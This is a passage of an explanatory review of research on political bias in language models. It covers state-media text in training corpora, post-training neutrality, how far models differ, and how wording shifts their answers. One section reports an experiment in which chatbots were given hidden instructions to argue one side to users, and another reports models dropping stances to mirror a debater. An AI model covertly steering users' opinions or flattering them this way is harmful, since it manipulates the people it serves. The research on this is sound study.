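Falcon 2's answers have a correlation of $r_1 = 0.88$ with RefinedWeb, and RefinedWeb has a correlation of 0.956 with Dolma 3. Falcon 2's answers must therefore have a correlation of between 0.70 and 0.98 with Dolma 3, even though Falcon 2's developers did not use that corpus.

Ceron and colleagues make no causal claim. Their most important finding for diversity of opinion may be that all the corpora leaned the same way on all eight issues, although different teams had collected and filtered the text. Filtering seems to affect mainly how strong a stance is. Developers who gather English web text separately may therefore end up with models that start from much the same politics. If so, a user who consults several of these models would find less disagreement than the number of companies suggests.

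### Adding state-scripted news

Text in other languages can differ more, partly because some governments control what their newspapers publish. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how this control affects models, the first five of them about China.

In the first, they collected about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected. Most were newspaper articles that followed government scripts. The rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then looked for the same sequences of words in CulturaX, an open training corpus with 189 million Chinese documents.

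About 3.1 million of those documents, or 1.64%, shared enough wording to suggest copying. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders and political institutions, the matching share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still train on most of the matching documents.

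Commercial developers don't reveal whether they use such text, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state-coordinated articles, gave models the first ten words of each, and checked how closely the completions matched the original. The models reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the general Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included this material.

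*Memorization Evidence*, part of the study's companion website, reports higher rates for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models could write answers up to four times as long and were told to continue the text without comment. The scoring also now accepts a match anywhere in the answer.

None of this shows that the text changes a model's answers. To test that, researchers have to train models on different text and compare them. Shangbin Feng and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2023, using partisan text. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026), Feng's team found that models picked up the political biases of their training text and carried them into other tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

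In their third study, Waight and colleagues similarly gave extra pre-training to copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training data. They trained one copy on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave these three copies, and a fourth with no extra Chinese text, the same training in following English instructions, and used GPT-4o to compare the four copies' answers to 144 questions about China.

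After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but less often. When the team asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model and a copy trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents both answered yes. A copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

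This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper, because the researchers controlled the text and kept the rest of the training the same. The comparison with unscripted news also shows that the effect goes beyond the choice of topics. But the 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The experiment probably also exaggerates the effect, because the text a model is trained on last tends to influence it most. Here the scripted news came after all the other pre-training, whereas in a commercial model it would be mixed with trillions of other words.

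### The same question in two languages

The extra training changed answers in Chinese the most, followed by answers in languages that share parts of the Chinese writing system, such as Japanese. Answers in English changed less. If commercial models were trained on similar text, their answers should therefore be more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

The fourth study tested this by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers after translation into a common language, without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, which is no different from guessing. The study then used language models to judge answers from more systems, and the figure for questions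 about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. In the fifth study, the pattern held across 952 questions that people had asked ChatGPT or Chinese question-and-answer sites about Xi or the Communist Party.

These comparisons show that the language of the question changes the answer, but they can't show that state media are the reason. People who write in Chinese might view China more favourably even without government scripts, or companies might put less effort into tuning their models' answers in Chinese.

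The sixth study looked for the same pattern elsewhere. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so that a single government could have a large influence on text in that language. The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four models, in that language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the English one. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, or the English answer was slightly more favourable.

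This last result is a correlation across countries, and press freedom tends to correlate with other factors, such as wealth and the amount of text online. Exiled critics of a government may also write more in English than critics in a democracy do. The team ruled out one alternative explanation, that models are generally more positive in some languages, by also asking about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern appeared only for the country where the language is spoken.

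Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study settles the matter and argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. That seems reasonable for China, where they found state-coordinated text in a training corpus, found traces of it in commercial models and showed that adding it to training data changes answers. For the other 37 countries, the link to training data is mostly an inference from the Chinese case. A direct test would need two versions of a commercial model, one trained without the state-coordinated text, and outsiders can't make those.

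The paper's models were out of date by the time it appeared, so the research team repeated the work on newer ones, according to their Good Authority article *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026). In *Model Audit*, all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, because its English answers were already strongly favourable.

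*Cross-National Audit* repeats the comparison of countries and again finds more favourable answers where the press is less free. Both audits leave out any question that a model refused to answer in either language. In the comparison of countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the results for different models don't cover the same questions.

One chatbot can therefore influence the opinions of two groups in different directions. If people in each language community move towards the answers they get in their own language, the communities' opinions could move apart.

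### How much state media each language contains

Li and colleagues measured how common state media are in many more languages. They searched FineWeb, a large open collection of web text used to train language models, for the websites of state outlets and extracted 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They count editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, and use a separate label for outlets whose content a government controls.

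| Language | State media's share of web pages | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

A high share doesn't always mean propaganda. In Norwegian Nynorsk, the whole share comes from independent public broadcasting. The government that controls an outlet may also be a foreign one. For example, the "controlled" label now covers the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Radio Free Asia. Still, in a language with little other text online, a few outlets can supply a large part of a model's training data. About a tenth of all the Uyghur pages come from controlled outlets.

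For Chinese, state media's share is 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted only articles on the outlets' own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere. Taking 12% of 1.64% gives about 0.2%, but the teams used different corpora and definitions, so the close match may be a coincidence. Counting by website probably misses much of the state's influence in other languages too.

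Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 to about 0.18% in 2025. Their share of English state media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, while state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. The last jump in their share of state media pages came mostly from independent publishers blocking the software that collects web pages.

State media can also reach a model after training, when a chatbot searches for documents. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about who owns disputed territories such as Crimea. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, each question in the languages of the countries involved, and gave the models articles from those countries' state media.

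When a model was given only articles from the country whose language the question was in, its answers differed more between languages. The effect was strongest for articles that the country had published in English for foreign readers. Pooling articles from all the countries that claimed the territory made answers more consistent, but it also moved them furthest from Wikipedia, which the researchers used as their standard of accuracy.

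### What post-training changes

Post-training affects how much users see of what a model absorbed from its corpus. The clearest change is towards neutrality. *Whose Side Are You On?* compares how models react to politicians' posts before and after tuning. The share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Meta's Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Alibaba's Qwen.

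In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) examined how this happens in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Before post-training, the model continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, and it continued a sentence about abortion access by calling it a right. So it took different sides on different prompts. After post-training, it described the Medicare proposal neutrally and summarised the arguments about abortion.

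Tam also looked at the numbers inside the model. Earlier work had found a pattern in them that distinguishes tweets by Republican members of Congress from tweets by Democrats. Across 84 prompts, the model's scores on this pattern spanned a range of 1.75 before post-training and only 0.40 afterwards. The pattern was still present after post-training. In the earlier experiments, strengthening it made the tuned model write more partisan text, though sometimes for the wrong party.

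Tam concludes that post-training hides the model's partisan knowledge without removing it, which would leave the neutrality fragile. Tam studied one small model and acknowledges that the scores from before post-training may not measure partisanship at all, because the measure was fitted to the tuned version.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four Llama and Qwen models on one of two sets of example answers. During the tuning, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions about contested topics to track how the answers changed. The WildChat set contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, and about 72% of its relevant examples are neutral. The Alpaca set contains generated tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant examples support the position in question.

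The models' answers quickly came to resemble the examples they were trained on. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. When it was trained on Alpaca, that probability rose by 1 point, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 15. Training on WildChat made both Llama and Qwen more neutral. Models can also become alike in this way, since two companies' models had both picked up the cautious manner of a third company's chatbot.

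The next stage, in which models learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a pair usually differ in style but seldom in position, so the model learns little about which position to take. They call the resulting change minimal, but on climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 points with one common training method and by 27 with another.

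When the researchers built pairs of answers that did disagree, the effect of training on them depended on the method. Direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model directly from the pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was preferred. A method that penalises the model for moving far from its starting point left its stances almost unchanged.

This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues, who found that OLMo 3 took the same sides before and after post-training and concluded that its political leanings came from pre-training. Part of the difference comes from what they measured. Ceron and colleagues asked models to agree or disagree, and their scores show which way a model leans. Bhatia and colleagues let models answer freely and counted neutral answers separately. A model could learn its leanings in pre-training, while post-training changes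 how often it reveals them.

Tam suggests that, for a similar reason, tests that force a model to choose may show a left-wing lean that users would rarely see in ordinary conversation. Tam didn't give Llama such a test, though, and a lean that appears only when a model is forced to choose could still matter to a user who insists on a direct answer.

Post-training can also change which side a model takes, so this can't be the whole explanation. According to Li and colleagues, Kai Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that even a small number of ideologically biased examples can shift a model's positions, including on topics the examples don't mention. OLMo 3 may have kept its positions because its post-training data leaned the same way as its corpus. No one in these studies gave models with opposite leanings the same post-training to see which influence was stronger.

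Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures this across several ways of tuning the same model. In the version tuned to reason at length, variety fell by 78% on PRISM, the collection of questions about values that Bhatia and colleagues also used. Most of this version's overall loss came when it learned from example answers written by only two other models. A second version, tuned to follow instructions, lost most of its variety when it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

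So the stage that barely changed most stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments can still make answers more uniform. A model might keep the same average leaning while giving unusual answers less often. But post-training doesn't have to reduce variety this much. A third version, which skipped both stages and was trained only with reinforcement learning, kept at least 71% of the original variety on every task.

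## How far finished models agree and differ

Someone who distrusts one chatbot's answer can ask another company's chatbot the same question. How much this helps depends on how different the finished models are. They may not differ much, since the corpora that researchers have compared lean in similar directions. Some researchers who compared finished models directly report clear ideological divides, while others find that rival companies' models are almost interchangeable. Both can be right, because they measure difference in different ways.

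### Differences between countries and languages

The broadest evidence of divides comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. They avoided political questionnaires, because models' answers to these change with the wording and few people use chatbots that way. Instead, they had 19 models from the US, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. The procedure had three steps:

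- The researchers asked a model to tell them about a person, such as Edward Snowden, who leaked secret files from the US National Security Agency. They did not mention politics.
- In a new conversation, they showed the description to the same model and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive".
- They turned these ratings into numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them over everyone who shared a label. The 61 labels, adapted from a scheme for coding party manifestos, record what a person supported or opposed.

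Models' answers differed clearly depending on the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, models were relatively positive about people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. In Chinese, they favoured supporters of China over its critics, and in Russian, they were more critical of the West.

Models from different regions differed in similar ways, so the effects of region and language add up. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher. The people the Chinese models rated higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The models from Arab countries differed most from the rest, but there were only two, both fairly small.

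Models from the same country differed too. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Baidu's model leaned further towards China and Russia than Alibaba's Qwen did. Buyl and colleagues attributed this difference to Baidu's focus on the domestic market.

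These results show the direction of the differences better than their size. Before comparing regions or languages, the researchers subtracted the average score for each label, which removes what all the models have in common. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a model that rates neutral text generously could seem to have written something favourable. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be "relatively small when considered in isolation", but could matter given how many people use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

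### Similarity on everyday requests

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, compared models without removing what they share. They turned real requests for writing help into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and combined these with 212 political issues that users had also raised, from cryptocurrency regulation to the death penalty. In November 2024, they gave eight models from Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI 1,000 of the templates for each issue, and collected five responses to each prompt. They used a separate run of one of the Meta models to sort the responses into refusals and five stances, from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable.

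To compare two models on an issue, the team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the shares of each model's responses that take each stance, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = H\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the responses are spread over the stances. The result is 0 when the two models respond identically and 1 when their stances never overlap. Averaged over all the issues, the least similar pair of models scored only 0.02.

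A divergence of about 0.02 is a bigger difference than it sounds, because the measure rises very slowly at first. Two models would diverge by that much if one wrote favourably 58% of the time and unfavourably 42% of the time, and the other did the reverse. Still, two such models would give many users the same stance.

The two clearest exceptions concerned China. Qwen usually wrote positively about China's political system and was often neutral about its internet restrictions, while the other models were more negative. This fits the divide that Buyl and colleagues found. Their list of people includes many foreign leaders and dissidents, about whom governments disagree sharply. The issues in *IssueBench* come from people writing in English, and few of these issues are likely to divide Chinese and American developers. *IssueBench* also left out Gemini and Grok, the two American models that Buyl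 and colleagues found furthest apart.

The models often shared a definite position. On more than 70% of the issues, each model took the same stance in at least half of its responses, although the prompts did not ask for one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was consistently favourable or unfavourable on 111 issues and consistently neutral on 69. Some of the 111 are uncontroversial, such as domestic violence, but they also include gender-inclusive language, which the model supported.

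Röttger and colleagues compared the models' answers on 20 of the issues with the opinions of American volunteers on a voting-advice website. They scored each issue from −1 to 1 by subtracting the share of opponents from the share of supporters. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20, at an average distance of about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. Sometimes the models agreed with one another more than with either party. For example, Democrats were almost evenly split on the ethics of the death penalty (−0.04), while all the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47.

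Users can usually get another view by asking for it. When the prompt named a positive position, such as "capitalism being good", GPT-4o-mini consistently took that side on 167 of the 212 issues, and it did so on 197 when the position was negative. It often added a point for the other side. The similarity between models therefore matters most to people who ask an open question and accept the first answer.

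Newer models seem to vary somewhat more. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked five models from companies other than OpenAI political questions that people had put to ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Three other language models classified each answer as conservative, neutral or liberal. The table gives the majority classifications for 883 questions.

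| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% |

Every model gave mostly neutral answers, and more liberal answers than conservative ones. If a conservative answer counts as −1, a neutral one as 0 and a liberal one as 1, the differences between the five newer models' averages account for only about 1% of the variance in their answers. Each model's answers vary far more from question to question than the models' averages differ from each other.

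But the averages don't show how often two models answer the same question differently. Grok's average was close to the original ChatGPT's because its conservative answers offset many of its liberal ones. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice, so a ChatGPT user who switched to Grok would notice a difference on those subjects.

The judges' verdicts are also imprecise. The three judges agreed with one another only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.38, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and all three came from companies whose models' answers they were judging.

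### Strong positions behind a mild average

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that average leanings are misleading in general. Their study, which has grown from 31 models to 43, uses political scientists' methods for placing politicians on a scale. They asked the models to act as members of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, as Supreme Court justices deciding 1,749 cases, and as voters answering 46 survey questions. They compared the answers with those of real legislators, justices and voters.

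How liberal the models appeared depended heavily on whom they were compared with. On bills, they mostly fell between the two parties, although they were more liberal on civil rights. On court cases, they were to the left of the moderate conservative justices. On the survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and some were further left than the average strong Democrat.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models look moderate overall because strongly partisan positions on different issues cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative ones on policing. The issues that stood out varied between models. Among eight models the researchers examined closely, Claude was the most conservative on abortion and Gemini was the most conservative on climate. Two models with the same average can therefore give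 users quite different answers about a particular policy.

In the survey results, though, the models' positions cancel out less across the group than this suggests. Counting each model's position on each issue separately, about half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

The researchers' own measure of consistency gives a similar result. They scored each conservative answer as 1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even mix and 0 when every answer is on the same side. The models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 82% liberal and 18% conservative answers. The median voter scored 0.79, which corresponds to about 73% of answers on one side. The models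 were about as one-sided as strong partisans (0.61) and more one-sided than most voters.

On court cases, the typical model's variance was 0.99, so it sided with each party's justices about equally often. This looks more like strong opposing positions cancelling out, but Aldahoul and colleagues point out that case descriptions rarely make clear which side is conservative. A model that couldn't tell would also end up in the middle, even without strong positions.

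### Whether these leanings reach users

A difference between models affects opinion only if users notice it and respond. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this with 1,523 Americans, each of whom considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk to a chatbot for three minutes or not at all, then asked whether they supported the proposal.

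Some people talked to a model that had scored as especially conservative or liberal on that topic. In half of these conditions, the model had hidden instructions to argue for its side, and in the other half it was told only to stay on topic. Everyone else who had a conversation talked to a model asked to present both sides.

Instructing the models to argue increased their influence by 10.6 percentage points. In the same kind of conversation without the instructions, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Both the conservative and the liberal models moved people in the direction they argued for. Averaged over all conversations with conservative or liberal models, with and without the instructions, people moved 3.5 points towards the model's side.

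This suggests that ordinary differences between models may do little to separate their users, at least after one short conversation. One reason may be that models barely express in conversation the positions they choose in a survey, which leaves users little to react to. Conversations without instructions ended on the model's supposed side only 50% of the time, compared with 60% when the model had been told to argue.

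The experiment doesn't rule out small effects. The researchers stopped early because they were unlikely to find an effect as large as the smallest they had declared meaningful. But that threshold was high, equivalent to a gap of about 11 points between people who talked to conservative and liberal models on an evenly divided issue. The final estimate still allows a gap of up to about 4 points. The researchers also recorded only whether people supported each proposal, and only once, so the study can't show whether opinions became more or less spread out.

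People's opinions shifted less when the model argued against their own party than when it argued for it, although the researchers had expected no difference. If others replicate this result, and each party's supporters mostly respond to arguments for their own side, the same mix of chatbots could push the two parties apart.

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a widely discussed analysis by Burn-Murdoch published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026, was more optimistic. It reported that all the main chatbots steered people away from extreme positions. But Grok moved the average user to the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved people to the centre-left.

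According to the news site Hvylya, a language model played the users, and each chatbot had repeated conversations with them about 61 topics from a large survey of American voters. Half of these users had a political profile based on real Americans' beliefs, and the rest had none. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using polling data on which chatbots each party's supporters use. He reported that the moderating effect held even when the chatbot had information about the user's politics.

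James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist writing in UnHerd (2026), objected to almost every step. His most important objection is to how the analysis calculated a user's final opinion. By his account, Burn-Murdoch gave a weight of 80% to the user's original opinion and 20% to the chatbot's answer. This is the averaging rule described earlier, with $a = 0.2$, and much of the conclusion follows from the rule itself. On a scale from 0 to 10, a user at 10 who reads an answer of 6 moves to 9.2, and one at 0 moves to 1.2. Users at either end of the scale cannot become more extreme, and they become more moderate unless the chatbot gives the same extreme answer.

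The weight of 20% is also doubtful. Rosen-Birch writes that it is based on a study of chatbots that researchers had told to persuade people, which is weak evidence about ordinary use. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues supports this objection, since models without such instructions had no detectable effect. The simulated users may also change their minds differently from real voters.

Rosen-Birch also accuses Burn-Murdoch of ignoring sycophancy. That seems unfair, because half the simulated users had political profiles and Burn-Murdoch says he accounted for sycophancy. A chatbot might still agree more with a long-term user than it did in these tests.

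The chatbots' answers were, on average, more moderate than the views of people at either extreme, and Grok's answers centred to the right of the others'. Whether real users would move toward these answers is a separate question. If they moved a fifth of the way, two otherwise identical users of chatbots whose answers were 2 points apart would end up 0.4 points apart.

### Similarity in open-ended writing

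Models may also resemble one another in the ideas and phrases they produce. The best-known evidence concerns open-ended writing rather than political opinion. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 real requests with many possible good answers, such as requests for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. In the main experiment, each of 25 models responded 50 times to each request.

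The team then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts with lists $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The similarity score for two responses equals 1 when the lists of numbers representing them point in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues treated 0.8 as a sign of strong repetition. When one model responded repeatedly to the same request, the average similarity of its responses exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Randomly paired responses from the whole collection typically scored 0.1 to 0.2.

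*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) challenged that comparison. Responses to different requests differ in topic, vocabulary and format, so almost any two sensible responses to the same request would score as more similar. A fairer comparison would use responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief.

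Schaeffer and colleagues found such pairs in the original team's data both by having a language model label the idea in each response and by grouping responses with similar embeddings.

| Pairs of responses to the same request | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embeddings | 32% |
| Pairs in one of the original repetition tests | 61.2% |

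Many responses with different ideas therefore pass the threshold. But the original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after the fairer comparison.

That last comparison mainly concerns one model repeating itself. Similarity between models matters more to someone who consults several chatbots, and the evidence for it is weaker. The pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the average for the least similar pairs of models. The most similar pairs of models were clearly higher, at 0.82.

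Another of the original measurements suggests that models keep some individuality. Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 responses to a request and picked the 50 most similar, which typically came from about 8 models. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would have come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were indistinguishable, the 50 would have come from about 22.

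The dispute also covers the paper's most striking example, metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues originally reported that these formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. The current version describes them more cautiously as two visible regions on a flattened plot. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of the responses they could obtain from the original study, and weaving in 3.3%. These figures refute the two-cluster claim, but they still show little variety.

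People might also choose the river, which is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither team has comparable human responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses to three requests, but discarded them because they suspected a language model had written most of them. Without a reliable human sample, these studies can show that models repeat themselves, but not that models are less varied than their users.

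Rewording the request reduced repetition somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 newer models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable responses. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### Why separate companies build similar models

Models agree partly because they are trained on shared text. Developers collect similar web pages and also train on text written by other companies' models. Jiang and colleagues suggest the second practice as one possible reason for the overlaps they found, though outsiders can't check this.

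Similar post-training methods may matter more for political leanings. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey questions to three models (Falcon 3, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a small Qwen 2.5) before and after tuning. Before tuning, the models were mostly near the political centre and gave a fairly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. Afterwards, all three were close to the average strong Democrat, and their positions were more alike.

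This conflicts with Ceron and colleagues' conclusion that OLMo 3's leanings came from pre-training. One possible reason is that models are bad at answering survey questions before post-training. Aldahoul and colleagues had to exclude a fourth model because, before tuning, it always chose the first option. The other three gave fairly stable answers when the order of the options changed, but they may still have misunderstood some questions, which would place them near the centre. Even if post-training only revealed an existing leaning, it would still make the models that users encounter more alike.

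Companies that train their models to show similar general virtues could end up with models that take similar positions on particular policies, even if the companies share no political aim. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model might support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, rather than because Democrats support it. They also cite earlier research in which models trained to be truthful tended to lean left.

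Neutrality policies could produce another kind of agreement. If every company trains its model to set out both sides of a contested question, users of different chatbots will read much the same summary. In *IssueBench*, each model was consistently neutral on 26% to 36% of the issues.

But newer models differ in how often they present both sides. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a *Washington Post* test of several models released in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only a left-leaning answer to 80% of the questions, compared with 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for only 7% and presented both sides for the other 93%. Even Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, gave only a left-leaning answer to half of the questions. Grok gave only a right-leaning answer on trans rights, which matches the public stance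 of its owner, Elon Musk.

Gemini's result also shows that these rankings are unstable. Buyl and colleagues found an earlier Gemini the most supportive of progressive values among the American models, but in this test its successor was the most balanced. The two tests used different tasks, and Google had changed the model in between, so it isn't clear which explains the reversal.

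## How wording, sources and the user's identity change the answer

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in Gemini's results by keeping the model fixed and changing one part of the prompt at a time: the wording of the question, the documents provided, or the information about the user.

Under the averaging rule, giving users different answers helps preserve their differences of opinion mainly when the answers align with the users' own views. That can happen if supporters and opponents of a policy word the question differently, or if the chatbot knows whether the user supports or opposes the policy.

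### Rewording the question or forcing a choice

Many early audits used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that scores people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Paul Röttger and colleagues criticised this practice in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to Triedman and Shmatikov's *MILLSTONE* (2025), Röttger's team found that models' answers changed when the models could reply freely instead of picking an option, and even after small changes in wording that kept the meaning the same.

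Newer models still tend to land in the same part of the chart. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a study in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter. It also concludes from earlier audits that answers depend more on the prompt than on the model. Both can be true because a model's score can change a lot without leaving that quarter. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-4o scored −5.3 on the social axis in English and −7.7 in French.

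Forcing a model to choose changes its answer most when it would otherwise avoid choosing. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research lab Convovo made two models name one candidate in each of almost 500 US races. *GPT elige demócratas, Grok elige republicanos* (Blanco, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of them and xAI's Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

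The two models' answers could hardly differ more, but forcing a model to choose can turn a slight preference into a completely one-sided result, as setting the temperature to zero does. The models might write similar summaries if asked an open question about the same race.

A model can also give incompatible answers to different questions. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. Many refused to predict the winner, so the researchers inferred a forecast from the models' predictions about exit polls.

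In a simplified version, suppose a model predicts that 80% of Kamala Harris's voters, 40% of Donald Trump's voters and 50% of all voters will give a certain answer. If Harris's share of the vote is $h$, then

$$80h + 40(1-h) = 50$$

so the model implicitly gives Harris 25%. The implied winner changed from one exit-poll question to another. Some predictions fitted no possible result, as when GPT-4o expected voters as a whole to be less optimistic than each candidate's supporters.

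Models can also abandon a stance during a conversation. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) tested nine large models on claims such as that abortion should be decriminalised, both by asking them directly and by debating with them. When a model behaved differently in the two settings, it most often held a position when asked directly but mirrored the other side in the debate. In such cases, an audit that used only direct questions would record a firm stance, but a user who argued back might soon see the model drop it.

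PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models' advice on moral dilemmas depended on whether an option was the "yes" or the "no" answer. People showed no such bias. Both models and people preferred doing nothing to taking action, but the models' preference was stronger.

### Existing policies and new ones

A chatbot that prefers doing nothing could end up defending existing policies. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for this in six chatbots, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026).

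In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks about pausing wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against the pause when it was a proposal, but advised keeping it when it was already policy and the staffer asked about repealing it.

The team wrote 24 scenarios, combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They ran each scenario with 100 sizes of trade-off, from 1% to 100%, describing the policy once as existing and once as new for each size. Each chatbot therefore answered 4,800 prompts. Another language model sorted the answers, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

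On average, the chatbots supported a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. The researchers also report that the odds of support were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. Odds are the probability of support divided by the probability of no support, so their ratio exaggerates what is roughly a doubling. The overall percentages give

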